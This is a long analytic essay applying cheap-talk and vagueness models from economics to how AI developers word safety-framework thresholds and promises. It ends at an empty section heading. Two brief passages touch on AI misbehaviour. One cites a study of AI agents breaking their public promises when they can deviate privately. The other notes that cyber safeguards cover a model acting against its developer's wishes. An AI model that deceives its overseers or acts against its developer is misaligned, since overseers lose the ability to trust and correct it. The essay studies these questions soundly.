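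The last premise also needs care, because outsiders often can't adjust their response by small amounts. A legislator, for example, may have to choose between passing a law and leaving developers to regulate themselves, whereas a customer can plan for any length of delay.

We can apply Smith's analysis of a choice between two actions to the developer. Suppose legislators will leave a developer alone if they expect it to wait more than six months. With the same bias as before, a developer that would wait at least 4.8 months wants to be left alone. It makes a strong promise, and the legislators infer an average resolve of 8.4 months and leave it alone. A developer with less resolve makes a weak promise, and the legislators regulate it. The developer escapes regulation in 60% of cases, compared with 50% if legislators could see its resolve. A biased sender can thus gain on average when the receiver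 has only two options, but not when the receiver can choose any action on the scale, because the receiver then corrects for the bias.

But this works only if developers that would wait less than 4.8 months prefer to be regulated. A company whose main aim is to release models quickly is unlikely to want that. A company that would like to wait but fears losing ground to competitors is more likely to, because a law could slow its competitors too. OpenAI's call for common industry standards after it had paused training fits the second case. If a developer opposes regulation no matter how long it would wait, it can't tell legislators anything useful about how long that is.

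### Ranking risks when every developer wants to look safe

*Persuasion by Cheap Talk*, by Chakraborty and Harbaugh, studies senders with state-independent preferences, meaning that what they want the receiver to do never depends on the facts. It shows that such a sender, such as one that always wants to look better, can still make credible comparisons if it has more than one thing to talk about.

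Wolitzky gives an example based on their work. A seller has two goods and wants to sell either one to a buyer who will take at most one. The seller knows what each good is worth to the buyer, and each value is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, independently of the other. Only the buyer knows the value of their alternative to buying, which is also equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1.

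If the seller says nothing, the buyer expects each good to be worth 1/2 and buys whenever the alternative is worth less, which happens half the time. If the seller names the better good, the buyer expects it to be worth 2/3, the average of the larger of the two values, and buys with probability 2/3. The seller has no reason to lie, because naming the wrong good would also lead to a sale with probability 2/3. The buyer also gains, ending up with an average value of about 0.72 instead of 0.625.

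A developer could similarly compare two risks. It may want to appear serious about both biological misuse and cyberattacks, but saying that it takes biological misuse more seriously implies that it takes cyberattacks less seriously. If outsiders care equally about both, it gains as much on one as it loses on the other, so it has no reason to lie about which it takes more seriously.

The comparison can also work when the sender cares more about one subject. Chakraborty and Harbaugh's example is a news network that knows how serious two political scandals are. It wants its audience to think both are serious, but it cares four times as much about the first. If it were asked which was worse, it would always name the first. But suppose each combination of seriousness is a point in a square, and the network reveals only which side of a straight line through the centre the truth is on. Rotating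 the line by half a turn swaps the two sides, so the side the network preferred at the start is the one it likes less at the end. At some angle in between, it must like both sides equally, and then it has no reason to lie.

We can calculate the audience's estimates at that angle if each scandal is equally likely to have any seriousness from 0 to 1. When the network plays up the first scandal, the audience estimates the seriousness of the first at about 0.56 and the second at about 0.26. When the network plays up the second, the estimates are about 0.44 for the first and 0.74 for the second. The audience discounts the network's emphasis on the first scandal because that is the story the network favours. Outsiders could treat a developer the same way if they knew it had more to gain from a reputation for preventing biological attacks than for preventing cyberattacks.

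But these comparisons don't reveal how resolute the developer is overall. In the network example, the second estimate plus four times the first is always 2.5, the same as if the network said nothing. Chakraborty and Harbaugh prove that when a sender gives fixed weights to several subjects, it can reveal almost everything except along one dimension. For a developer that wants to look safe, that dimension is the weighted total of its resolve across all the risks. A customer could learn which risk the developer would take more trouble over without learning whether it would wait two weeks or a year.

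Lipnowski and Ravid (2020) study a more general class of these senders. We can think of one of their examples, as Wolitzky presents it, as an adviser (the sender) selling to a client (the receiver), who can buy one of two products or neither. The adviser earns a commission of 1 for selling the first product and 2 for selling the second. Only one product suits the client, and each is equally likely to be the right one. The client will buy a product only if at least three-quarters sure that it is the right one.

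The adviser always recommends the second product when it is right, and also recommends it a third of the time when the first is right. If the adviser recommends the first product, the client knows it is right and buys it. If the adviser recommends the second, the client is exactly three-quarters sure it is right and buys it half the time. The adviser earns 1 on average either way. An earlier version of the paper, *Cheap Talk with Transparent Motives* (2018), describes the general method as reducing the information that benefits the sender until every message is worth the same to the sender.

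### Why these comparisons may be fragile

In all these examples the sender is indifferent between its messages. Wolitzky warns that even a slight private preference could therefore make communication break down. Suppose the seller makes a tiny amount more on one of the two goods, but the buyer doesn't know which. Since the seller is otherwise indifferent, it will always recommend the more profitable good. If half of sellers profit more from one good and half from the other, the buyer learns nothing from the recommendation about which good is better. The adviser has a similar problem, since it is willing to lie exactly a third of the time only because it is indifferent.

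*Robust Communication* (2025) also points out that a sender whose preferences don't depend on the facts has no incentive to be honest in these equilibria. A small preference for honesty could provide one. If the seller felt slightly uncomfortable recommending the worse good, it would name the better one unless the extra profit on the worse one outweighed that discomfort.

Chakraborty and Harbaugh argue that communication remains possible when there are only a few kinds of sender, as long as the sender has information about enough subjects. They argue that it also remains possible, under mild conditions, if the sender is very likely to have the preferences that the receiver expects. However, in *Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, Levy and Razin extend Crawford and Sobel's model to several dimensions and find that when the conflict of interest is large enough, communication is possible only under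 assumptions that must hold exactly.

The objection is serious for AI developers because outsiders don't know exactly what each company has to gain. A company might emphasise its work on cyber risks because it takes them more seriously, or because it is about to bid for a government security contract. Readers who know about the contract can allow for it, but others may take the emphasis as evidence about the company's safeguards when it mostly reflects its sales plans. A developer's ranking of risks is more credible when people inside the company would object to a false one.

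### Stein's model of the Federal Reserve

The closest precedent for treating a safety framework as cheap talk is *Cheap Talk and the Fed* (Stein, 1989), which applies Crawford and Sobel's model to the Federal Reserve. The Fed has private information about its future policy and wants to manipulate public expectations. Stein concluded that it can't credibly announce its exact goals, but can credibly announce ranges that contain them.

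Conlon's *Can the government talk cheap?* explains the model, which has two periods. In both, the Fed wants an exchange rate of T and an interest rate of zero, where zero stands for the rate it prefers. The public knows the interest-rate target but not T. The Fed can act only by setting the money supply in the second period. More money raises the exchange rate but lowers the interest rate, so the Fed compromises and sets the money supply at T/2.

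The first-period exchange rate depends on what the public expects the Fed to do later. To bring the rate to its target, T, the Fed needs the public to expect a money supply of T, which is twice what it will provide. It therefore wants the public to believe that its target is 2T. If the public believed exact announcements, a Fed with a target of 5 would announce 10.

If the Fed announces only ranges, exaggerating would move the public's expectations too far to be worthwhile. Suppose the largest possible target is 35 and all targets are equally likely. The positive targets can then be divided into ranges of 0 to 1, 1 to 6 and 6 to 35. If the Fed's target is 5 and it honestly announces the middle range, the public expects 3.5. If it announces the top range instead, the public expects 20.5. The Fed wants the public to expect 10, so it tells the truth because 3.5 is closer to 10 than 20.5 is.

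Each cutoff in Stein's model is six times the previous cutoff, minus the cutoff before that. The ranges grow much faster than in the standard Crawford–Sobel case because the Fed wants to exaggerate more when its target is larger. The highest range covers more than four-fifths of all positive targets, however many ranges the Fed uses. Similarly, if each AI developer wanted to seem, say, twice as patient as it was, the strongest promise would cover most developers.

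Haubrich (1995), in *Vagueness, Credibility, and Government Policy*, quotes Stein's explanation of why communication is possible: "Not all types want to create the same expectations". This is the third premise in applying Stein's model to AI developers. In the model, it follows from how the economy works, because a Fed with a higher target needs the public to expect more money. No one seems to have derived a comparable result for developers.

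Another model of monetary policy shows what happens without this premise. Oh and Garfinkel (1990), in *Strategic Considerations in Monetary Policy with Private Information*, consider a central bank that has a private forecast of the demand for money. The bank wants people to expect low inflation and agree to lower wages, so that it can then raise output with a little more inflation than they expected. Because it can offset any change in money demand it forecasts, it wants the public to expect the same inflation whatever the forecast. Its announcement of the forecast therefore isn't credible on its own. *When and how much to talk* finds that, with private information of this kind, imprecise announcements are meaningful only if the authority can somehow commit itself, which may mean giving up a lot of flexibility. A developer that always wants to look safe resembles this central bank more than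 Stein's.

### Objections to Stein and limits of the analogy

Conlon argues that Stein's result depends on an implausible reaction by the public. Suppose a Fed with a target of 5 departs from the usual ranges and announces that its target is between 4 and 16. The statement is true, and if the public takes the midpoint, it will expect exactly 10, as the Fed wants. Feds with other targets would use the same trick, and the announcements would lose their credibility. To prevent this, the public has to treat every new range as if it were one of the old ones, so at some point a tiny change in the announcement must make the public's expectation jump from 3.5 to 20.5.

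Haubrich adds that a large and varied audience makes such jumps less likely. Different listeners may change their minds at different points, which would make the average response smooth and let the Fed again adjust it by small amounts. This makes the model harder to apply to safety frameworks, whose readers include legislators, investors, recruits and competitors.

Conlon accepts that cheap talk is more plausible when the receiver faces a discrete choice, such as whether to take a job or pass a law. Some readers of safety frameworks face such a choice. A developer may be able to adjust its wording gradually, but a recruit can only accept or decline a job. However, if many recruits each need a different amount of reassurance, a small change in wording could still change how many accept.

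The analogy with Stein is close in other respects. Like the Fed, a developer announces how it will behave in future and has private information about its own aims as well as the outside world. Outsiders must act before they see what it does. But the Fed makes policy decisions regularly, so the public has many chances to compare its statements with its conduct, while a developer may face only a few decisions that test its resolve. The developer's competitors may also respond to its promise by speeding up or slowing down, which can change how long it is willing to wait.

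The Fed's announcements give Stein some support, though they also suggest another reason for being imprecise. Wake Forest University's *New economic research suggests less can be more in Federal Reserve announcements* (2026) contrasts the Fed's 2011 promise to keep rates low "at least through mid-2013" with times when it called policy "data dependent". Even the 2011 promise gave only the earliest date at which rates might rise. The researchers studied announcements from 1994 to 2025 and found that Treasury markets reacted more strongly to news when the Fed's guidance was more precise. A central bank might therefore choose imprecise language to avoid large market swings, even if the public would believe an exact statement.

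Gati and Handlan (2025), in *Reputation for Confidence*, model a central bank that is unsure of its own forecasts and cares how confident the public thinks it is. The bank in their model is deliberately imprecise, but less so when it is more confident. They compared the model with internal Fed documents and newspapers and found that it largely matched how the Fed communicates, except that the Fed responded less to its reputation than the model predicted. A similar test for AI developers would need internal records of how long each company was prepared to wait when it wrote its framework.

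### Existing models of AI developers' promises

The closest existing models of AI developers' promises change at least one of Crawford and Sobel's main assumptions. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies whether AI agents, rather than developers, break their own public promises when they can deviate privately.

In *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021), developers in a race can agree beforehand to act safely, but the agreement takes effect only if all of them accept it. A developer that accepts and then acts unsafely may be punished by the other developer or by an outside institution. Developers that refuse to commit don't face this punishment, so the model treats acting unsafely in the open differently from acting unsafely after promising safety. The model is useful for thinking about who would sign a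 commitment, but the promise isn't cheap talk because breaking it can lead to punishment. The developers also choose only whether to commit, not how precisely to word the commitment.

Rosenstock (2023), in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, proposes using signalling theory to study how developers show that their work benefits society. She argues that an explicit ethical commitment signals good intentions only if the developers that make it reliably behave differently from those that don't. In her account, signals can also acquire meaning gradually and without planning, as some practices succeed and spread. Vague wording could spread this way if companies that used it did better than those that didn't. She doesn't derive how many different promises developers could credibly make.

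*A model of early warning systems in an AI race* comes closest to the problem of a biased sender. Two competing labs each have private evidence of a risk from AI, and each decides whether to share it and whether to undertake a costly safety project. A lab that receives a warning may suspect that its competitor has exaggerated the danger to slow it down. Selective disclosure that makes a warning look more severe can therefore undermine trust in the evidence. A warning is most credible when the other lab is close to being able to verify it. The labs' private information is about how dangerous AI is, not about how long a developer would wait.

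## The difference between coarse and vague statements

In the cheap-talk model with a bias of 0.1, the strong promise covers every developer that would wait at least 3.6 months for its safeguards. A developer could convey the same thing by writing that it would delay a release by at least 3.6 months. That statement is coarse, because it leaves open whether the delay would last 4 months or 12, but it isn't vague, because it gives an exact minimum.

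A phrase like "meaningful uplift", where uplift is the extra help a model gives someone attempting a dangerous task, has no exact boundary. In Crawford and Sobel's model, "meaningful" could label an interval as well as a number could, but outsiders who knew the convention would know exactly where the interval began. Blume and Board (2008), in *Intentional Vagueness*, point out that the receiver in that model always knows which states a message refers to, and the sender always knows how the receiver will respond. The model can explain why a developer reveals little, but not why the developer leaves readers unsure what its words cover.

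### Borderline cases and the sorites paradox

Lipman (2025), in *Why is Language Vague?*, contrasts describing a person as "above six feet" with describing them as "tall". "Above six feet" is coarse because it is less informative than "six foot two", but it still picks out a definite set of people. "Tall" is vague because no particular height separates tall people from the rest.

Words like this give rise to the sorites paradox, named after the Greek word for a heap. *Vagueness* (Égré, 2026) sets it out as three statements that all seem true: ten thousand grains make a heap, adding or removing one grain never changes whether a collection is a heap, and one grain is not a heap. But anyone who accepts the first two can take away one grain at a time and conclude that a single grain is a heap, which contradicts the third.

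"Meaningful uplift" can lead to the same problem. Suppose novices complete 20% of a set of simulated laboratory tasks without a model's help. A model that raises this to 21% gives them trivial help, while one that raises it to 70% clearly gives them meaningful help. But the developer might get from 21% to 70% through hundreds of updates that each add a tenth of a percentage point. No single update seems to turn trivial help into meaningful help, so the developer could release all of them without ever deciding that it had reached the threshold. A threshold set at a gain of 15 percentage points would avoid this problem.

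De Jaegher and van Rooij argue in *Strategic Vagueness, and appropriate contexts* that a vague word is appropriate only when the cases fall into clearly separate groups. "Tall" works well in a room of jockeys and basketball players, but not for a line of people who each differ only slightly in height from the next. By that standard, "meaningful uplift" would be more appropriate for a developer that released a much stronger model every two years than for one that updated its model every few weeks.

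A hypothetical borderline model raises novices' success rate by 10 points, from 20% to 30%. Reasonable people could agree on that figure and still disagree about whether the uplift is "meaningful", so repeating the test wouldn't settle the matter. They might also disagree about what to count. Égré notes that a word like "intelligent" leaves open which qualities matter and how to combine them. "Meaningful" similarly leaves open whether 10 points matter more if the model helps with the hardest step.

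"Uplift" can also be ambiguous if a framework doesn't specify a baseline. The baseline could be novices using a search engine or novices using last year's models, and uplift over either one could be measured exactly. One more sentence in the framework would remove that ambiguity, but "meaningful" would still be vague.

### Lipman's theorem

Lipman's paper asks why people use vague words when they could agree on precise ones. Its abstract reads, in full, "I don't know."

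In his model, a speaker observes something, such as a person's height, and sends a message to a listener, who then acts. Both always receive the same payoff. In a precise language, the speaker always uses the same word for the same height, so each word corresponds to a definite set of heights. In a vague language, the speaker sometimes uses one word and sometimes another for the same height, so the listener learns only that the word is more likely for some heights than for others.

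Lipman proves that if any pair of strategies gives the speaker and listener their highest possible payoff, some precise language does too. A speaker who picks words at random is effectively picking at random from several precise languages. The vague language's payoff is the average of theirs, so one of them must do at least as well. The same argument applies to a listener who responds at random. The resulting pair of strategies is an equilibrium because the speaker and listener share a payoff that is already as high as it can be, so neither can gain by changing.

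The theorem holds no matter how few words the language has. A shortage of words can make a language coarse, but it doesn't give the speaker a reason to be vague.

Lipman illustrates this with a listener who has to collect a Mr X from an airport where two other people are also waiting. The listener can see who is tallest and who is shortest but can't judge exact heights, and may approach only one person. With no description, the chance of finding Mr X is one in three. Now suppose a speaker can describe Mr X's height, but has only two words for it. The best language uses one word if he is taller than the population median and the other if he is shorter. The listener approaches the tallest person on hearing the first word and the shortest on hearing the second, and succeeds with probability 7/12, or about 0.583.

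In another, worse equilibrium, one word means middling and the other means either very tall or very short. On hearing the second word, the listener approaches the tallest or the shortest person at random. The chance of success is about 0.43. The speaker's words still have sharp boundaries and only the listener's response is random, so the example isn't a close match for a vague word like "tall".

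In a closer example, heights run from 0 to 1, all equally likely, and the speaker says "tall" with a probability equal to Mr X's height, so nine times in ten if his height is 0.9. Otherwise the speaker says "short". The listener should still approach the tallest person on hearing "tall" and the shortest on hearing "short", and succeeds with probability 0.5. This is better than having no description, but worse than the 0.583 from the precise language.

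Lipman considers several common defences of vague words. One is that people can't observe height exactly. He replies that the speaker would still have some belief about the height and could sort those beliefs into sharp categories. Another is that "tall" has to mean different things for newborns and basketball players, but each group could have its own cutoff. A third is that people learn words from examples and never find out where the cutoff lies. Lipman answers that they could look it up and measure, though he concedes that the defence has some appeal for qualities that are hard to quantify, such as niceness. Uplift is probably harder to quantify than height but easier than niceness. A developer can measure success on a test, but can't as easily measure how closely the test resembles a real attempt to make a weapon.

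The theorem doesn't cover a developer that wants outsiders to overestimate its resolve. Lipman sets conflicts of interest aside because he doubts that they are the main reason language is vague, and he cites work showing that vagueness can help when interests differ. His result is more relevant to readers who want what the writer wants, such as a safety team applying its own company's framework. If the team finds "meaningful uplift" too vague to apply, it would have been better off with a precise phrase, though the company may have chosen the vague one to manage outsiders' expectations.

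A conflict of interest between sender and receiver isn't enough to produce vagueness. Lipman notes that in Crawford and Sobel's original model, the receiver always has a single best action, and almost every sender strictly prefers one response to another. Neither has a reason to randomise over outcomes. A theory of vague thresholds therefore needs something besides a biased sender.

### Lipman's postscript and the dispute over meaning

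Lipman wrote the paper in 1999 and has changed little of it since. In a postscript from February 2025, he explains that he wanted to show that the standard models fail to explain why vagueness is useful. He thinks it obviously is useful, even to people trying to communicate clearly, and he never meant to show that it is useless.

In the postscript, Lipman also replies to *Explaining vague language* (Égré and Spector, 2024), which argues that he confuses using a vague word with using a word in a vague way. Its example is a mathematician who switches at random between writing "x ≤ y" and "y ≥ x", although neither expression is vague. Lipman answers that readers would understand both perfectly, so he wouldn't call them vague in that situation either. But he accepts that he doesn't distinguish a vague word from a vague use of one, because he is inclined to doubt that words mean anything apart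 from how people use them.

Suppose a developer always added safeguards when uplift reached 15 points and never below that, and everyone came to know this. On Lipman's view, "meaningful uplift" would have become a precise term for that developer. On Égré and Spector's view, the phrase would still be vague, although readers could predict what the developer would do. Readers can't learn much about how a developer uses the phrase until it has made many such decisions in public.

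Kipper, in *Why Vagueness Persists but Doesn't Proliferate in Natural Language*, also rejects random word choice as a definition of vagueness. He proposes that speakers of a vague language send almost no signal in the gap between two regions. A developer following this pattern would announce that a 2-point model was below the threshold and a 40-point model above it, but say nothing about the 10-point model.

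### How misunderstanding can help

When interests conflict, both sides can gain from a language that listeners sometimes misunderstand. De Jaegher and van Rooij show this with a story about Romeo and Juliet, but their payoffs also fit a developer and a business customer. The developer is equally likely to be patient or hasty. The customer can plan for a long delay or a short one, or hedge by splitting its order between the developer and a rival. The first number in each cell is the developer's payoff and the second is the customer's.

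| | Plan for a long delay | Plan for a short delay | Hedge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient developer | 3, 3 | 1, 0 | 0, 2 |
| Hasty developer | 1, 0 | 0, 3 | −1, 2 |

Suppose the customer always understands the developer and believes it. A hasty developer would then claim to be patient, since that raises its payoff from 0 to 1. The customer would learn nothing from the claim and hedge, which is the outcome both kinds of developer like least. De Jaegher and van Rooij find only one other equilibrium, in which both sides randomise between options they like equally well.

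Now suppose the customer sometimes misses or mishears a statement. It hears a claim of patience correctly 45% of the time and otherwise hears nothing clear. It hears an admission of haste correctly 52% of the time, hears nothing clear 28% of the time, and mistakes it for a claim of patience the remaining 20%. The customer plans for whichever delay it thinks it has heard about, and hedges if it has heard nothing clear.

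A hasty developer that admits to being hasty now gets 0.2 × 1 + 0.52 × 0 + 0.28 × (−1), or −0.08. If it claims to be patient, it gets 0.45 × 1 + 0.55 × (−1), or −0.10, so it does slightly better by being honest. A patient developer gets 1.35 by being honest and 1.12 by lying. A customer that hears a claim of patience can be 69% sure it is true. Planning for a long delay is then worth 2.08 to the customer, just above the 2 it would get from hedging. On average the customer gets about 2.29. The customer and both kinds of developer do better than if the customer ignored what the developer said and hedged.

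This works because a claim of patience is more likely to be lost, and the customer hedges when it is. Only a patient developer, not a hasty one, gains enough from being believed to take that risk. In 2003, De Jaegher compared this to a handicap, because only a sender with a good reason would accept such a high chance of its message being lost.

Blume and colleagues add noise to Crawford and Sobel's model and work through a case with a bias of 0.1, as in the example of developers that would wait up to 12 months. Suppose a random message replaces the developer's with a probability of 1 in 126. There is then an equilibrium with three messages instead of two, with cutoffs at about 0.5 and 3.8 months. Outsiders who hear the weakest promise allow for a possible error and plan for a delay of 1.2 months, which is exactly what a developer with no patience would want. The least patient developers are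 therefore willing to identify themselves. The gain is small, since the residual variance falls only from 0.0308 to 0.0300. Developers also still choose their messages by sharp cutoffs, so their choice of words remains exact even though the noise makes outsiders less certain.

If the noise theory applied to "meaningful uplift", some readers would expect safeguards for the 10-point model and others wouldn't, and this scatter would let frameworks convey more about resolve than clear wording could. But De Jaegher and van Rooij point out that this works only if the receiver can see how noisy the message is and the sender can't control how the receiver interprets it. Otherwise a hasty developer would pretend to use unreliable wording while making sure that its claim got through. Developers have a lot of control over interpretation, because they can privately tell a large customer what they mean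 by "meaningful" or publish examples of models that would and wouldn't qualify.

De Jaegher and van Rooij themselves find it hard to connect noise with natural language. They prefer an account in which the speaker's words depend on a context that the listener observes only imperfectly. In their example, Juliet says "I love you" if she loves Romeo, but also if she merely likes him and has just had an excellent evening. Romeo doesn't know how good her evening was. Similarly, a developer might promise more in a month when it felt confident about its safeguards, and outsiders would have to guess how much of the promise was due to that mood.

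### Choosing words close to another developer's

Blume and Board find that when readers already interpret a language in different ways, a biased speaker often does not try to be as clear as possible.

In their model, we can think of a developer as having either low or high resolve, scored 0 and 1. The developer picks a phrase on a scale from 0, the weakest, to 1, the strongest. Readers' interpretations scatter around that phrase in a bell curve, and readers respond according to how likely they think the developer is to have high resolve. Suppose three-quarters of developers have high resolve, the bias is 1/2, and the scatter has a standard deviation of 1/2. Developers with high resolve then choose the strongest phrase, 1, and those with low resolve choose 0.26, although 0 would identify them more clearly.

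A developer with low resolve and a bias of 1/2 wants a response halfway between the two extremes. It would do better with a stronger phrase if readers expected it to choose 0, and with a weaker one if they expected 0.52. At 0.26, it has no reason to move in either direction.

This deliberate vagueness disappears when the bias is small enough. It grows with the conflict of interest, at least in equilibria that are stable under small adjustments. Clearer language doesn't necessarily reduce it. By Blume and Board's formula, the developer with low resolve would choose 0.63, much closer to the strongest phrase, if readers' interpretations scattered half as widely. If the bias were 0.6 and three-quarters of developers still had high resolve, a noisy language would allow some communication, while a perfectly clear one would allow none.

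Suppose a patient developer would add safeguards at 5 points of uplift and a hasty one only at 30. The hasty developer could write "30 points", but that would make it easy to identify as hasty. It may prefer "meaningful uplift", which sounds closer to the patient developer's position. Some readers would then expect safeguards for a model with 10 points of uplift, though the hasty developer never intended to add them.

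The model also predicts that the developers with the most resolve will use the strongest and most distinctive wording available. If these developers also write "meaningful uplift", the model can explain why others copy the phrase, but not why the developers with the most resolve chose a vague one. Comparing wording would therefore require independent evidence of which developers have more resolve.

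### Not knowing the speaker's vocabulary

A speaker who has no wish to mislead can also leave a listener guessing. *Vague language and context dependence* (Lim and Wu, 2023) illustrates a 2013 model by Blume and Board with a customer describing a colour to a tailor. A customer who knows the word "burgundy" will use it for burgundy and keep "red" for red, while one who doesn't know it will use "red" for both. A tailor who hears "red" and doesn't know the customer's vocabulary can't tell whether to rule out burgundy.

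Lipman thinks the usual objection based on his theorem doesn't apply to this model. The speaker's choice of words is a precise guide to everything the speaker privately knows, which includes the speaker's own vocabulary as well as the colour. The listener can't separate the two, so the word is vague about the colour.

A developer's tests limit how precisely it can describe a model's capabilities. One developer may be able to report that a model gives 10 points of uplift, give or take 3, while another has only a few experts' impressions to go on. When a developer reports "no meaningful uplift", readers who don't know how good its tests are can't tell whether it found almost none or couldn't have detected 10 points. This explanation for vagueness doesn't require the developer to be biased. But it implies that a developer will become more specific as its tests improve, so it can't explain why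 a developer with a reliable measure would still withhold the number.

Lim and Wu broaden the idea to any word whose cutoff depends on something the word doesn't mention. In one of their examples, Alice scores a job candidate's ability from 0 to 100, Bob scores the candidate's personality on the same scale, and the committee should hire if the total is at least 100. Each may say only "high" or "low". Alice speaks first and says "high" for 50 or more. Bob should then say "high" for 25 or more if Alice said "high", and for 75 or more if she said "low". The committee hires if Bob says "high", and is right 87.5% of the time. If Bob had to use the same cutoff whatever Alice said, and she kept hers at 50, the committee could be right at most about 81% of the time.

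A shifting threshold could be useful in a framework for the same reason. Ten points of uplift might matter a lot if anyone can order dangerous genetic material, and much less if every supplier screens its customers. A fixed number would be too strict in one case or too lax in the other. Lipman would answer that the framework could set a separate number for each case. Lim and Wu reply that the available language sometimes can't describe the context, but a framework's writers could usually describe at least the conditions they already know about. If they don't, a reader who sees a model with ten points of uplift released without safeguards can't tell whether conditions have improved or the developer has become more tolerant of risk.

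### Vague words that express the speaker's uncertainty

Égré and Spector treat a vague word as having an open threshold. "Tall" means taller than some height t, and the listener has to guess both the person's height and the value of t. They show that a speaker can convey more about their beliefs with such a word than with any precise range.

In their example, a speaker estimates attendance at an event in multiples of ten. The speaker gives 40 people a 64% chance, 30 and 50 a 16% chance each, and 10, 20, 60 and 70 a 1% chance each, and has ruled out 0 and 80. The narrowest range the speaker can be sure of is "between 10 and 70", but a listener who hears that will treat all seven numbers as equally likely. A listener who hears "around 40" will give 40 a 20% chance, with lower chances for numbers further away. This listener's probabilities are closer to the speaker's. On a standard measure of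 the gap between two sets of probabilities, where zero means they are identical, the gap is 0.65 for "around 40" and 0.89 for "between 10 and 70".

"Meaningful uplift" would work more like "tall". Suppose a reader thinks that a model's uplift is equally likely to be 0, 10, 20, 30 or 40 points, and that each of those values is equally likely to be the lowest the developer would call meaningful. If the developer then says that the uplift is meaningful, the reader's average estimate rises from 20 points to about 27. The reader still gives 10 points a 13% chance, down from 20%, whereas an announcement of "at least 20 points" would have ruled out 10 points entirely.

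This theory suits a developer that doesn't know how much uplift would be dangerous. A threshold of exactly 15 points might suggest knowledge that the developer doesn't have. But Lipman objects that a speaker could state the probabilities, and that his theorem would then favour doing so. Égré and Spector accept that their result excludes explicit statements of probability, which they consider cumbersome in ordinary speech. That is a reasonable defence of saying "around 40" in conversation, but a weaker one for a published policy, where a developer has room to state a one in four chance that 10 points would be dangerous and a three in four chance that 20 would. The defence also assumes that the developer has such probabilities in mind. Lipman suspects that people's view of the world is often itself vague, and knows of no model that captures this.

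### Circumstances that nobody foresaw

Lipman suggests another reason for vagueness, which he thinks existing models can't yet handle. People who write contracts often use terms such as "taking appropriate care" or "with all due speed" because they can't imagine every situation that might arise. A precise duty could later commit them to something they don't want, so they hope the meaning of "appropriate" will be clear enough when a situation comes up.

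The same reasoning supports some vagueness in capability thresholds. Suppose the 10-point model gives little help to novices working alone but is very good at coordinating dozens of them, which the test never measured. A threshold of 15 points on that test would not apply. A threshold of "meaningful uplift" could apply, and a developer that took the danger seriously could then add safeguards without first rewriting its framework.

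A customer who insists on "appropriate care" is setting a standard for someone else, and a court can decide what was appropriate. But a developer usually decides for itself whether its model provides "meaningful uplift", so it can use the term's flexibility to excuse an inconvenient result as well as to cover an unexpected danger. Outsiders would have more reason to welcome the vague term if an independent party interpreted it.

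Unforeseen circumstances also can't explain why a developer would leave out the cases it foresees. The developer could say that a score of at least 15 points on a named test always counts as meaningful, and that other evidence of comparable danger counts too. Under this wording, the 10-point model would still be open to judgement, but a 40-point model would automatically count as meaningful.

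## How current frameworks word their thresholds and safeguards

OpenAI and Anthropic mix exact figures with open-ended phrases in their frameworks. They mostly use figures to set deadlines, baselines and how much harm counts as a disaster, and open-ended phrases to describe when a model has become dangerous and when its safeguards are good enough.

### The versions in force in December 2026

OpenAI's current Preparedness Framework dates from April 2025, when the company wrote that it expected to update the text again before any of its models reached Critical. In August 2026 it announced a rewrite because, as Constantin reported, the framework no longer fitted the systems OpenAI was building. It was still working on a framework for its newer practices on 28 September, according to OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. It does not appear to have published the new text by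 early December, so outsiders have the 2025 wording and later posts about what the company now does.

OpenAI's second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026), is its legal compliance text. The newest version of Anthropic's voluntary policy, the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, appears to be 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026.

Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI also have frameworks, which METR compared with the others in 2025. Wording from that year may be out of date. For example, METR used version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, and Anthropic issued five more versions between February and July 2026.

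### OpenAI's cyber thresholds

Cyber capability is a good place to compare wording because developers agree that it matters. Every member of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has published a framework that names advanced cyber threats as a key risk, according to the forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026). The forum concedes that setting thresholds for these threats can be challenging. Cyber is also the only category in OpenAI's framework where the safeguards listed for a High-capability model include protection against the model acting against its developer's wishes.

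A hypothetical model attacks the networks of small firms that have up-to-date software and ordinary security. It succeeds in three attempts out of ten, and a human operator has to correct it about once per attack.

OpenAI classes a model as High if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up cyber operations. One way is by "automating end-to-end cyber operations against reasonably hardened targets". "Reasonably hardened" is vague. An unprotected home computer clearly doesn't qualify and a bank's network probably does, but a small firm with ordinary security is a borderline case. "End-to-end" is ambiguous. It could mean that the model carries out every stage of an attack, or that it does so without help. OpenAI adds "without human intervention" only at the Critical level, which suggests that a High model may need some help, but the definition of High doesn't specify this or how often an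 attack has to succeed. Two careful readers could therefore put the hypothetical model on different sides of the threshold.

A model reaches Critical if it can carry out new kinds of attack against well-defended targets when given only a general goal. It also reaches Critical if it can, without human intervention, find and develop zero-day exploits (attacks on flaws the defender doesn't yet know about) "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems".

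That last condition is coarse because it covers models of very different ability, though it excludes any model that needs an operator's help. "Many" is vague in the same way as "heap", and "all severity levels" is ambiguous. Suppose a model working alone finds only severe flaws in five systems and only minor or moderate ones in ten others. It has found flaws at every level across the fifteen systems, but not at every level in any one of them.

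Press coverage may give readers a different threshold. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) describes Critical as the ability to find unknown flaws in secure systems, or to attack well-protected targets "with little or no human guidance". This description omits "many" and "all severity levels" from OpenAI's definition and makes its one fairly sharp condition vague. A model could meet this description and still fall well short of OpenAI's threshold.

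OpenAI's legal document doesn't make the thresholds much more precise. It has three tiers, and Tier 3 repeats the Critical wording almost exactly. Tier 2 repeats the wording about bottlenecks and adds that the model gives "substantial capability uplift to small organizations". Tier 1 includes models that may give "material technical assistance" to attacks using known methods. The hypothetical model's help is surely material, but readers could disagree about whether it is also substantial. OpenAI says the tiers seek to quantify capabilities and calls the thresholds measurable, but the published descriptions contain no scores or success rates.

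The same document is much more exact about harm. It covers risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident. The Preparedness Framework's range starts higher, at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Outsiders can learn from these figures how bad a disaster has to be for OpenAI to include it, but not how capable a model has to be before OpenAI thinks it could cause one.

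### Thresholds that are missing

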